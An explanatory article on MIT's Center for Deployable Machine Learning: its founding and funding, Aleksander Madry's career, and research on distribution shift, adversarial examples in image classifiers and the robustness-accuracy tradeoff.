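# The MIT Center for Deployable Machine Learning and the Reliability Approach to AI Safety

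## What does it mean for a machine-learning model to be ready to deploy?

The MIT Center for Deployable Machine Learning (CDML) is a research effort to make machine-learning systems robust and reliable enough for real-world use. The computer scientist Aleksander Madry (Mądry in his papers) and colleagues set it up around 2019 within the campus-wide MIT Quest for Intelligence. Machine learning means fitting a program to examples instead of writing its rules by hand, and deploying a model means letting people or other software act on its outputs. Models that do very well in the laboratory often do worse once deployed, partly because of how researchers score them.

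### How a classifier gets its score

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a chest X-ray, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "tumour" or "no tumour". Its output depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train it, developers collect inputs that people have labelled (the training data) and choose a loss function, a formula that gives a high number when the model's output is far from the correct label and a low number when it is close. A training algorithm then adjusts the parameters in small steps to lower the average loss.

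A model with enough parameters can fit every training example perfectly, so developers learn little from its accuracy on those examples. Instead, they count its mistakes on test data, which are labelled inputs held back from training. Standard accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model gets right, so a model that answers correctly on 9,500 of 10,000 test images has a standard accuracy of 95%.

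A developer wants to know how a model will perform on cases that do not exist yet. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) explain in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* that nobody can measure error over everything the world might produce, so researchers use test error as a proxy and assume that future inputs will come from the same distribution as the test inputs, meaning the same source with the same mix of cases. Goodfellow (2018) observed in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that most machine-learning work has traditionally relied on this assumption, usually called "independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d. When it holds, accuracy on a large test set is a close estimate of future accuracy. Recht and colleagues calculate that with 10,000 test images, chance alone should move a model's accuracy by no more than about one percentage point either way.

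They then tested what happens when someone tries hard to keep the assumption true. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that the field had used for almost a decade to measure progress in image recognition. The team built a new ImageNet test set by repeating the original procedure, using photographs from the same website and a similar period, the same labelling instructions, and workers from the same online marketplace. The best model's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%, and most others lost a similar amount or slightly more, a drop equal to roughly five years of progress in the field.

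The ranking of the models hardly changed on the new images, and the newest models lost the least accuracy. This is evidence against the suspicion that developers had, over the years, tuned their models to the quirks of the old test images. The researchers favored the explanation that the new images were slightly harder, and they could recover the old scores almost exactly by selecting only the easiest candidates. A test score is therefore a fairly good guide to which of two classifiers is better, but a much poorer guide to how many mistakes either one will make next year, which is what a hospital needs to know when deciding whether to install a classifier.

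### How the assumption breaks

Recht and colleagues tried to hold everything constant. In ordinary use nobody does, so the data a model receives differ from the data developers trained it on, a difference known as distribution shift. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets from real applications to study this shift and distinguishes two forms of it.

In domain generalization, the inputs come from a source that was absent from training. One medical example is a classifier that detects tumour tissue in microscope slides. It learns from slides from some hospitals and then has to work at another, where the laboratory may stain tissue differently and the scanner may produce different images, even though the disease is the same.

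In subpopulation shift, every source appears in training but the proportions change, and the goal is for the model to do well on each source separately. The same benchmark includes satellite photographs to be sorted into 62 kinds of land use, with training images from before 2013 and test images from 2016 onwards. One model correctly classified 55.3% of the images from the Americas but only 32.8% of those from Africa, a region with far fewer pictures in the dataset. This dataset combines both forms of shift, since the years differ as well as the regions. Training methods designed to cope with shift did not close the gaps that Koh and colleagues found across the benchmark.

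*WILDS* is good evidence that natural shifts can greatly reduce performance, but it cannot show how often they do. Koh and colleagues included a dataset only if its shift caused a large drop in performance, and they left out several others, including one on recognizing objects seen from a car in different places, because accuracy barely changed.

The other way the assumption can fail is through deliberate tampering. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong. An attacker can find one with little more than the methods used in training. As Mądry and Kolter explained in *Adversarial Robustness*, a conference tutorial from December 2018, training works out how to change the parameters to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and works out how to change the input to raise it. The simplest version of the attack, the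 fast gradient sign method, shifts every pixel by the same small amount, each in whichever direction raises the loss.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a network in the ordinary way to read handwritten digits. It scored 99.2% on the untouched test images. When they attacked it by shifting each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale where the distance from black to white is 1, it scored 6.4%. Much smaller changes can be enough for photographs. Mądry's slides *Robustness and Interpretability* include a favourite example of his, a picture that a model labels "pig" with 91% confidence. After someone adds a faint pattern that people cannot see, the model labels it "airliner" with 99% confidence. The slides also show that an attacker may not need to calculate changes to pixels, because rotating and shifting a photograph can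 be enough, and that one research team 3D-printed a turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle from most angles.

Standard accuracy does not measure any of this, so researchers added a second score, robust accuracy. It is the share of test inputs that a model still gets right when an adversary may alter each one within a stated limit. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) expresses the limit as a set of allowed changes, most often all changes below a certain size. An input counts as correct only if the model's answer stays correct under every change in the set. Leaving the input unchanged is one of the allowed changes, so robust accuracy can never be higher than standard accuracy.

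Any such figure holds only for the set of changes used to measure it. A high score against small pixel changes is no evidence that a model can handle rotated pictures, and Tsipras and colleagues think the right set of changes has to be chosen for each field of use. Researchers also usually cannot try every allowed change. They run the strongest attack they have, so the published figure may overstate the model's robustness until someone finds a better attack.

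### Average-case and worst-case performance

Standard accuracy measures average-case performance, or how well a model does across all test inputs. It counts every input equally, so a model can score well overall while often failing on one kind of input. Worst-case performance may refer to the model's results on the most damaging alteration of each input, as in robust accuracy, or to its score on the group of inputs where it does worst.

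Suppose a clinic uses a model on 1,000 scans: 950 show a common condition and 50 (5%) show a rare one. Model A reads every scan of the common condition correctly and misreads every scan of the rare one. Model B makes mistakes at the same rate on both kinds of scan.

| | Common scans right (of 950) | Rare scans right (of 50) | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worse kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 950 | 0 | 95% | 0% |
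| Model B | 893 | 47 | 94% | 94% |

A developer who chooses by overall accuracy picks model A, which misreads the scan of every patient with the rare condition. Model A's overall accuracy also depends on how common that condition is. If more referrals raise the rare condition to 20% of the clinic's scans, A's overall accuracy drops to 80%, while B's stays at 94%.

The pattern also appears in real data, though less starkly. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a model to judge from photographs of celebrities whether a person's hair is blond or dark. They divided the photographs into four groups by hair colour and gender. The smallest group, blond men, made up 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures. The model was right on 94.8% of test pictures overall but on only 41.1% in its worst group. Its accuracy on the training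 data was at least 99.9% even in the worst group, so the training results would not have revealed the problem.

Sagawa and colleagues then trained a second model to minimize the loss of whichever group was doing worst, instead of the average loss, and stopped training early to keep it from memorizing its examples. Worst-group accuracy rose 47 points to 88.3%, while overall accuracy fell three points to 91.8%. Many deployers would accept that tradeoff, but developers who look only at the average would consider the second model worse.

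Their method needs someone to name the groups beforehand, and often nobody can. In medicine, a label such as "lung cancer" covers tumours that look quite different from one another. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) found performance differences of up to 20% on subsets that matter to doctors. The problem is still open. According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), the standard audit in medical imaging splits results by recorded categories, so it misses failures caused by image properties that no one recorded. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) likewise points out that existing training methods mostly assume the records are complete. A hospital that finds no weak group may have checked only the groups it records.

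No model can be right under every imaginable change. Mądry and colleagues point out that an adversary who may shift each pixel by more than half the range from black to white can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, on which no one could do better than guess. Sagawa and colleagues make a similar point about groups, that a developer who prepares for too wide a range of possible futures ends up with a model tuned to implausible ones. Worst-case performance therefore always means the worst case within some range of changes, and a claim that a model is ready to deploy is incomplete until someone specifies that range.

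### Madry's statement of the problem

By late 2018 Madry had made the gap between testing and use his main theme. At an MIT symposium on 20 November, he headed one of his slides "The Big Lie of (Supervised) ML", supervised learning being learning from labelled examples. He meant the i.i.d. assumption, under which a model is trained and tested on one distribution of data, although people then use it on another. In an interview for MIT News' *3Q* the following month, he said that even decent average-case performance had been a major challenge until recently, and that with this improved, the next hurdle was worst-case performance. He thought the common belief that training data represent the real world "too optimistic", and borrowed an example from his MIT colleague David Sontag. A major disaster could cut the data available on emergency-room patients, and a model that didn't account for the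 change would make unreliable predictions. He and Kolter ended their tutorial by calling for "more of a worst-case mindset".

He repeated the argument to wider audiences, first in a 2019 conference keynote, O'Reilly's *Is AI human-ready?*, and then in MIT's *Minimizing Risk*, a January 2020 profile. In the profile, he said that people seem ready for AI in nearly every part of their lives, but that the question driving his own work was "Is AI ready for us?" He argued that the field had largely got its algorithms to work at all, so attention should move to resilience and worst-case performance. He left open how much robustness researchers can build into a model, and what they might have to give up for it.

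The historical part of this claim is somewhat oversimplified. Machine learning worked on average when the test data came from the same source as the training data. When the source changed, average accuracy fell on both the satellite photographs and the new ImageNet test set, though only a little on ImageNet. This makes Madry's recommendation more urgent, because a developer who cannot rely on average performance has even less reason to trust a model in rare cases. The recommendation also depends on the stakes. For a service that suggests films, average performance is probably close to the right measure, since each mistake does little harm. Madry's examples were health care and driving, where a single mistake can kill. In March 2020 he told MIT News, for *Doing machine learning the right way*, that researchers did not yet understand the technology well enough to trust it there. A 2025 Schmidt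 Sciences profile of the computer scientist Aditi Raghunathan described a similar problem in language models that do well on standardized tests but falter when someone rephrases a question.

Madry's question reflects the reliability framing, the view that the main safety question is whether a system does its intended job dependably in the conditions where people use it. People who hold this view want to see how the system performs in those conditions, including on rare cases and tampered inputs.

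The catastrophic-risk framing is the view that the main safety question is whether a system could cause or enable very large, possibly irreversible harm. Someone who takes this view asks what the system can do, who could use it destructively, and whether it might pursue aims its developers and users never intended, a failure known as misalignment.

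## How was the Center founded, and who paid for the work around it?

The November 2018 symposium where Madry criticized the i.i.d. assumption was probably also the first public step towards the Center. It appears to be the event that MIT lists as a Workshop on Robust, Interpretable Deep Learning Systems in its 2018–19 annual report on the Quest. Madry organized it with Antonio Torralba, a computer-vision researcher and the Quest's first director. The talks covered how to attack and defend deep neural networks (models that pass an input through many layers of calculation) and how to visualize what they respond to. About 200 people came, including some 40 graduate students who presented posters.

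The link between the workshop and the Center is an inference. Madry had a leading part in both, the Quest hosted both, and both dealt with robustness and interpretability, meaning how far people can understand what a model is doing. But the Quest's priorities at the time did not include reliability, or whether a model is dependable in use. Its faculty had proposed four long-term "moon shots", on common sense in robots, how people learn language, groups of people and computers that solve problems together, and computer models of the brain. They had also proposed three "missions": to use MIT's library collections for machine learning, to write an AI curriculum for schools and to build tools for researchers in other fields. The Center therefore probably owed more to researchers who already worked on robustness than to the Quest's plans.

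### Dating the Center

MIT announced a research agreement with the insurer Liberty Mutual in April 2019 and an AI programme with the US Air Force the following month. MIT seems to have made no such announcement for the Center, so its starting date has to come from documents that mention it in passing.

MIT left the Center out of its 2018–19 report on the Quest, although it included several other new ventures. It finished the report no earlier than September 2019, since the text mentions a competition that Facebook announced that month. By January 2020, MIT was introducing Madry as the Center's leader in the profile *Minimizing Risk*. In March, MIT News reported that he and his colleagues had "recently founded" it. The mission statement was public by then, as Eponymous Pickle quoted it that month in the blog post *MIT Center for Deployable Machine Learning* (2020). MIT still called the Center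 new in its 2019–20 report on the Quest.

The Center was probably founded in late 2019, between September and the following January. The January limit is firm, but the Center may have been founded before September, because a center can exist for months before it appears in an annual report.

In January 2020 the Quest became one of the research arms of the new MIT Schwarzman College of Computing. Torralba, who had organized the workshop with Madry, stepped down as the Quest's director within months of the Center's founding to lead the faculty in artificial intelligence and decision making. Three co-directors replaced him: the neuroscientist James DiCarlo, the computer-vision researcher Aude Oliva and the roboticist Nicholas Roy.

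### Mission and members

In its mission statement, the MIT Center for Deployable Machine Learning cites the "super-human" results of the best models and says it expects machine learning to change almost every part of life. It says this will happen only if models can withstand both random and adversarial corruptions, if they support reliable decisions, and if people without any expertise in machine learning can understand and work with them. The last condition fits the Quest's aims at the time, since half of the Quest, a division called the Bridge, existed to give AI tools to experts in other fields. The statement does not mention flawed training data, which Center members also studied.

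MIT wrote more bluntly in the 2019–20 report that most AI systems "aren't ready for prime time" because they fail outside the narrow settings their designers had in mind, are vulnerable to malicious interference, and may do more harm to society than expected when used at scale. It described the Center as a group of faculty experts in interpretability, security, computer vision and applied machine learning, led by Madry.

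The names come from MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL), where most of these people did their research. Its profile pages *Antonio Torralba* and *David Sontag* list the Center as an affiliation of both professors, and the pages *Hussein Mozannar*, *Chandler Squires*, *Christina Ji* and *Zeshan Hussain* do the same for four graduate students. Sontag works on machine learning for health care, and Madry had borrowed the emergency-room example from him. Some of the profile pages show a "+10" counter beside Madry's name, and others show "+7". If the counter gives the number of other people on the list, the Center had about ten members on CSAIL's website.

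Mozannar also belonged to Sontag's Clinical Machine Learning Group, and Torralba to CSAIL's Vision Group. So the Center looks more like a shared label for existing research groups than a laboratory with its own staff. MIT's report on CSAIL for the same year, *Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory*, mentions "virtual centers" among the laboratory's activities. The phrase would suit the Center, though the report does not apply it to the Center. A name on the list therefore does not show that the Center paid for that person's research.

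### What a company could buy from the Quest

The Quest sold companies membership at three levels. The table lists the terms and the members in the two years for which MIT's reports also describe the Center. The second year's figures are from the 2020–21 report on the Quest, where MIT repeated the prices.

| Level | Price and commitment | What the company received | Members, 2019–20 | Members, 2020–21 |
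|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | $275,000 a year for three years | Events, access to students and faculty, previews of research and tools | 8 | 2 of the Quest's own, 7 through the MIT-IBM lab, 1 through the MIT Energy Initiative |
| Exploratory | $1 million a year for three years | The same, plus research projects developed with Quest researchers and engineers | 1 | Shell, through the MIT Energy Initiative |
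| Visionary | $5 million a year for five years | Joint projects, early access to results, the option of placing company researchers at MIT | 1 (Liberty Mutual) | Liberty Mutual |

The fall in Discovery members from eight to two may only reflect a different way of counting, since MIT did not say in the first year how many of the eight had come through the IBM lab. At list price, the ten members in 2019–20 would have paid $8.2 million a year, including $5 million from Liberty Mutual. The Quest itself spent only $2.3 million in fiscal year 2020. The rest probably went to researchers through their own departments or had not yet been spent.

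Besides members, the Quest had three "research affiliates" in 2019–20: the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, the Liberty Mutual collaboration and the Center. MIT published much more information about some of them than others.

It reported that the IBM lab had a $240 million investment over ten years, 93 grants to 23 departments, laboratories and centers, and leadership divided between MIT and IBM. It reported $25 million over five years for Liberty Mutual, with seven grants worth $2 million in the first year and ten worth $4.5 million in the second. Some of the funded projects were close to the insurer's business, such as software to analyse the language of insurance policies and the outcomes of legal cases. The list of topics also included fairness in machine learning, data privacy and security, and decisions that take account of risk, which are all close to the Center's field.

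MIT reported no sponsor, funding amount or grants for the Center in either year. The Center's website and CSAIL's page about it don't list a sponsor either, and no other public document seems to. Companies may have supported the Center without publicity, but it is somewhat more likely that the Center had little money of its own, since MIT named the sponsors of the other two affiliates in the same pages. In 2020–21, MIT counted the IBM lab as a collaborator instead of an affiliate, which left the Center and Liberty Mutual as the only research affiliates.

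### Money for the members' research

Members of the Center had sponsors through other programmes. The programme closest to the Center's subject was the Trustworthy and Robust AI Collaboration between CSAIL and Microsoft Research, which paid for joint projects on the safety, reliability and intelligibility of AI systems. According to MIT CSAIL, Madry was its faculty lead, and it funded five projects in 2018 and five more in 2019. One of the first five was "Towards ML you can Rely on", which Madry ran with his students Dimitris Tsipras and Kai Xiao. Microsoft also supplied computing time on Azure. MIT CSAIL does not say how much money Microsoft contributed. The collaboration began before the Center and continued after the Center's first year, holding a public discussion in December 2020 on what robustness means in machine learning and another event in May 2021. Madry's group also wrote software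 with Microsoft researchers.

The records conflict on what funding Madry received after 2018. MIT's 2019–20 report on CSAIL lists "Uncertainty and Robustness at Scale" as his current project in the Microsoft programme. The programme's own website lists a project with almost the same title under the statistician Tamara Broderick, funded in 2018. One list may name the wrong researcher, or the project may have passed from one to the other.

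The Air Force funded the MIT–Air Force AI Accelerator, which began in 2019 as a five-year programme with $15 million a year. The Accelerator launched ten three-year projects in January 2020, about the time the Center became visible. Fifteen research teams shared the work. An even split would have given each team about $1 million a year, but MIT does not say how the money was actually divided.

Madry led one team, on explainable machine learning for decision support, and Torralba was one of its two co-leaders. Madry also co-led RAIDEN, the Robust AI Development Environment, under the engineering professor Asu Ozdaglar. Both subjects fit the Center's mission. Each team had at least one lead from Lincoln Laboratory, which MIT runs for the US Department of Defense.

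The IBM lab paid for work by other members. In 2018–19, Torralba and two colleagues at the lab were developing tools to find which parts of a neural network had caused a mistake, so that developers could retrain those parts. Sontag was using medical insurance claims to look for patterns of illness and prescriptions that precede opioid addiction. MIT does not name the researchers who received Liberty Mutual's grants, so there is no way to tell whether any were Center members.

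All this was a small part of CSAIL's income. The laboratory's research volume in the 2020 fiscal year was $84.5 million, from sponsors including the National Science Foundation, several military agencies, Boeing, Samsung, Pfizer and Toyota's research institute. Madry also held a National Science Foundation award for early-career faculty. The Quest's own spending was minor compared with these sums, so most of the money for research associated with the Center probably came through CSAIL.

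### Could the sponsors steer the research?

No sponsor of the Center is on record, so nobody can test directly whether one influenced it. Sponsors did have a formal say in neighbouring programmes. According to MIT, Liberty Mutual solicited the proposals and awarded the grants itself. IBM shared the leadership of its lab with MIT.

The Microsoft programme is the most informative case because it paid for Madry's own work. Its committee consisted of Eric Horvitz and Evelyne Viegas from Microsoft Research, and Madry and CSAIL director Daniela Rus from MIT. MIT CSAIL lists only MIT people on the five 2018 projects, while all five 2019 projects include at least one Microsoft researcher. Horvitz was a partner in one of the 2019 projects, on robust machine learning for high-stakes predictions, under MIT professor John Guttag.

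Joint research programmes normally pair people from both sides, and the list for 2018 may leave out Microsoft's partners. But a company with half the seats on a committee and staff on the projects can influence which proposals succeed. A professor who knows this may also write proposals that the company is likely to approve. The company would then never have to refuse anything, and the public record would look the same as if it had no influence.

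The best evidence that sponsors did not set Madry's agenda is that his line of work was already under way when they began funding it. Madry, Makelov and colleagues published their method for training models to resist adversarial attacks in 2017. Microsoft's first projects date from 2018, Liberty Mutual began funding research in autumn 2019, and the Air Force projects started in 2020. Madry had spent a year at Microsoft's research laboratory in New England after his doctorate, but he was then working on the theory of algorithms and had not yet turned to machine learning.

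The Center's public description of most AI systems as unready is weaker evidence that sponsors did not influence its agenda, because a company that sells AI services, an insurer and an air force all have reasons to want dependable systems. A researcher who explains why current systems fail and offers to repair them is useful to all three. If sponsors had an effect, it was more likely on which questions received money. A project that concludes that nobody should build a certain system would be harder to fit into a programme of this kind than one that makes a model more reliable. Madry did tell MIT News in 2020 that "building something cool" was not a good enough reason to build it, and that he wanted his students to think about whether they should.

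The rejected proposals and the terms of the agreements would help settle the matter, but MIT has not published them. Comparing what Madry's group worked on with company money and with public grants would also help. This is possible in principle because researchers usually acknowledge their funders, but many papers list several, so it is hard to tell which sponsor paid for which question.

### What became of the Center

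The Quest soon moved away from the Center's subject. In the 2020–21 report, MIT described a "substantial repositioning" of the Quest around long-term projects called missions, each of which had to start from a basic question about animal, human or collective intelligence. The year before, MIT had said that a mission should address a problem on which natural intelligence outperforms current AI. The question of whether a hospital can rely on a classifier does not obviously fit that description. The Quest received 31 proposals and committed $2.6 million to four full missions and six smaller "seedlings", none of which was a renamed version of the Center's programme.

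Madry still had a role in the new plan, leading the mission on collective intelligence with the management professor Thomas Malone. The mission studied how groups of people and AI systems can make better decisions together. The economist Daron Acemoglu and the psychologist David Rand were among their collaborators. The Center remained a research affiliate, but its entry in the annual report shrank from a full paragraph to two sentences.

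Madry was still director of the Center in March 2023. Later that year he joined OpenAI and set up its Preparedness team to test the company's models for "catastrophic risks" before release. In July 2024, OpenAI moved him to research on reasoning. Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*, wrote that the new role did not seem nearly as prominent as the old one, while Reuters' *OpenAI reassigns AI safety leader Madry, The Information reports* (2024) quoted chief executive Sam Altman, who called it a very important research project. CNBC added that Madry would still work on safety and that he was on leave as director of the Center. He left OpenAI in May 2026 but announced his return on 19 October, in a post reproduced in La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026). He wrote that when he left, he had thought making AI more useful to people was most important,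 but that AI progress had since entered "a different regime" in which safety had to be a central priority. He is to work with the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026), he remains on leave from his MIT professorship.

Infobae says he directed the Center before joining OpenAI, but two years earlier CNBC had described him as a director on leave. He may have given up the post in between, or Infobae may have summarized his career loosely. No successor has been publicly named.

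The Center's web pages do not show whether it is still active or has quietly stopped work. In June 2026 its own site still carried the mission statement that the blog had copied word for word in March 2020. The text under the heading "Team" gave no names, though photographs may have taken their place. MIT CSAIL also has a page for the Center, *Center for Deployable Machine Learning (CDML)*, on a development copy of its website, which invites visitors to contact the leads of the member groups directly. The page is dated 21 January 2026, so someone at CSAIL still thought the Center worth listing then, unless the date records only an automatic transfer from the old site. The students' pages were last updated between November 2022 and October 2024. MIT does not seem to have announced the Center's closure, but the pages show no sign of an event, a grant or a new member since Madry left for OpenAI.

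## What did the robustness research find, and what does robustness cost?

Before the Center opened, Madry's group had published two results, in May 2018 and May 2019, on what developers might have to give up for robustness. Both shaped much of the research that followed. The National Science Foundation (NSF), Intel, Google and the Sloan Foundation supported the 2018 work by Tsipras and colleagues. The NSF and Intel also supported *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), along with Microsoft, Analog Devices and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab.

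### A proof that robustness can cost accuracy

Researchers had some reason to expect that making a model robust would not lower its standard accuracy, meaning its accuracy on unaltered inputs. The usual method is adversarial training, in which developers repeatedly find the most damaging allowed change to each training input and then adjust the model to get the changed input right. This trains the model on harder examples, and when training data were scarce it did raise standard accuracy, most clearly on handwritten digits.

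With full datasets, Tsipras and colleagues found the reverse. One of their tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as dogs, frogs and planes. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A normally trained network got 92.2% of the untouched test pictures right and none of the attacked ones. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy to 41.9% but cut standard accuracy to 79.6%. Mixing ordinary pictures into the training raised standard accuracy by about five points and lowered robust accuracy by about four.

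To find out whether such a loss could be unavoidable, they invented a classification task simple enough to analyse completely. Each input is a list of numbers and belongs to class +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first number equals the class with probability p and its opposite otherwise. If p is 0.95, a classifier that reads only this number is right 95% of the time. The list also contains d weak clues, each drawn at random from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curve is centred at η for class +1 and at −η for class −1, where η is a tiny positive number.

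With 10,000 weak clues and an η of 0.03, the sign of any one clue matches the class only about 51% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 reduces the random variation by a factor of 100, so the average has the correct sign about 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for standard accuracy will therefore rely on the weak clues and largely ignore the first number.

Suppose an adversary can change every number by up to 2η, which here is 0.06. Subtracting 0.06 from each weak clue of a +1 input moves the centre from 0.03 to −0.03, and a classifier that averages the weak clues then picks the wrong class 99.9% of the time. A classifier that reads only the first number keeps its 95% accuracy, because that number is always +1 or −1 and a change of 0.06 cannot flip its sign.

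Tsipras and colleagues proved that every classifier on their task faces this trade-off. If a classifier's standard accuracy is at least 1−δ, its robust accuracy is at most δ·p/(1−p) against an adversary who may change each number by 2η or more. With p = 0.95, p/(1−p) is 19, so a classifier that is right on 99% of ordinary inputs (δ = 0.01) has robust accuracy of at most 19%. The limit is 76% at 96% standard accuracy and 95% at 95% standard accuracy. The classifier that reads only the first number reaches the 95% limit.

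Suppose a classifier has to be right on 99% of 10,000 inputs, so it can make at most 100 mistakes. On about 500 of the inputs, the first number points to the wrong class while the weak clues together point to the right one. The classifier makes a mistake whenever it follows the first number in one of these conflicts, so it can do so in at most 100 of the 500, or 20%.

The adversary then reverses the weak clues in every input. In 9,500 inputs, the first number is still right but the weak clues now point the other way. These inputs look exactly like the earlier conflicts, so the classifier follows the first number at most 20% of the time and gets at most 1,900 of them right. In the other 500 inputs, every clue now points to the wrong class. The classifier could get some of these right only by sometimes going against all the clues, which would cause mistakes on ordinary inputs. Making the same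 number of mistakes in the conflicts instead would give it far more right answers under attack. It can therefore get at most 1,900 of the 10,000 inputs right, or 19%.

More training data would not remove the conflict, because even the best possible classifier for ordinary inputs is fragile on this task. But the training method does matter. Tsipras and colleagues also showed that a common type of simple classifier, trained in the ordinary way on this task, has over 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs and under 1% on attacked ones. Adversarial training brings the same classifier to 95% on both.

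The theorem proves that for some tasks no classifier can be both very accurate and robust, but it does not prove that recognizing photographs is one of them, since it uses a task built to have this property. People are an obvious counterexample for photographs, as they easily recognize the pig in Madry's altered picture. Tsipras and colleagues replied that people do worse than models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile patterns that people ignore. They added that even if a perfect classifier exists, current models may still depend on such patterns and lose accuracy when training stops them from using those patterns. Their experiments on real pictures support this last claim, which is weaker than the theorem.

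Another team found a similar pattern in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), which compared 18 ImageNet classifiers that had not been trained for robustness. The more accurate models were easier to fool. According to the team's fitted curve, fooling a model with 80% accuracy takes a change about a third the size of the one needed at 60%. They suggested that telling similar dog breeds apart requires sensitivity to small differences, and that this sensitivity also makes a model easier to fool.

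### The experiment with wrong labels

The toy task did not show whether real photographs contain similar weak clues. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that models are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they have learned real patterns in the data. Many researchers had seen these examples as defects caused by quirks of a particular training set or by the odd geometry of inputs with thousands of pixels.

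They defined a feature as any function that turns an input into a number, such as a measure of how furry an animal looks. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does so after an adversary makes the worst allowed change to each input. A useful feature that isn't robust is called non-robust, like the weak clues in the toy task. Ordinary training rewards a model for using any feature that predicts the label, so a faint pattern that people can't see counts as much as a tail or ears.

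To check whether such features exist in real pictures, they built a training set in which nearly everything a person can see is wrong:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training picture they chose a target class. In one version they chose it at random. In the other they used a fixed rule, so that, for example, every dog got the target "cat".
3. They altered the picture very slightly, until the classifier from step 1 assigned it to the target class. A person would still see a dog.
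4. They replaced the correct label with the target, so the altered dog went into the new training set as a cat.
5. They trained a new classifier on this set in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test pictures, which they had not altered and which kept their correct labels.

They repeated the procedure on Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet sorted into a few broad classes such as dogs, birds and fish.

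| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 test pictures | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed-rule result is stronger evidence, although the numbers are lower. If the new classifier had learned from the visible shapes, it would have learned to label dog shapes "cat" and would have mislabeled the dogs in the test set. It could only get them right by using the faint patterns, which it had seen in other pictures labeled "dog". The drop from 95.3% to 43.7% indicates that those patterns are only part of what an ordinary model uses.

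In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built a dataset containing mostly the features that an adversarially trained model used. For each training picture, they started from an unrelated picture and adjusted it until the model's internal representation of it matched that of the training picture. Ordinary training on this dataset, without adversarial examples, produced a classifier with good standard accuracy and considerable robustness. When they built the dataset using an ordinary model instead, the resulting classifier had almost no robustness. Vulnerability to attack therefore depends partly on the training data, as well as on the training method.

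The same idea could explain why a change designed to fool one model often fools others that different people trained on different data. If the useful but fragile patterns are in the pictures, separately trained models will tend to learn the same ones. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-rule set. The designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by attacks on the original model.

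### What the critics found

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to comment and published six comments with replies in August 2019. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two of the commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, independently rebuilt the relabelling experiment and got it to work, though both had been sceptical. Replication matters especially in this field because researchers design both the attacks and the defences, and can easily fool themselves with a weak attack. The disagreement was over what the result meant.

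Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the small alterations might carry faint traces of ordinary, robust features, so he trained a simple classifier that could use only those features. Trained on the random-target set, it reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test pictures, so robust features explain a good part of that result. Goh compared his figure with 88%, which appears to be the ImageNet score. The leak looks larger when compared with the CIFAR-10 score of 63.3%. Trained on the fixed-rule set, his classifier scored 6.8%, worse than guessing, and he concluded that non-robust features plausibly explain most of the accuracy there.

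Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attacker can also find adversarial examples that rarely fool other models. He trained ten extra classifiers and searched for alterations that fooled his target model while the ten still gave the right answer. These alterations fooled the target 98.6% of the time but a freshly trained classifier only 0.8% of the time, whereas an ordinary attack fooled the fresh classifier 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with these new examples, the resulting classifier got 2.5% of the test pictures right, against 23.7% in his replication with ordinary attacks. It had learned to match the visible shapes to the wrong labels.

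Nakkiran also constructed a task that contains no fragile patterns. Each image is all black or all white with a little noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can tolerate very large changes to these images. A large network was also robust after one pass through the data. But when Nakkiran trained it until it fitted 99.9% of its 10,000 examples, including the wrong labels, a tiny change was enough to flip its answer on almost every test image. A network can therefore also become vulnerable by memorizing wrong labels.

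Eric Wallace of the Allen Institute for AI found that a new model can also learn from another model's ordinary errors, or from its predictions on unrelated pictures. The relabelling experiment might therefore have been one case of a model's labels passing on what it has learned. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, agreed but did not see this as a rival explanation. If a model has learned to associate green backgrounds with frogs and labels a horse in a green field as a frog, a second model trained on that label learns the same association. The association would help the second model classify new pictures only if it also held in the real data.

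In their broader response to the critics, they narrowed their claim. They said they had never meant that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, or that the dataset alone causes them. They meant that some vulnerability comes from patterns that help classification, so fixing the bugs will not remove it. This narrower claim has held up better than the paper's title. Nakkiran's evidence is compatible with it, and he concluded that some adversarial examples are bugs and others come from useful patterns.

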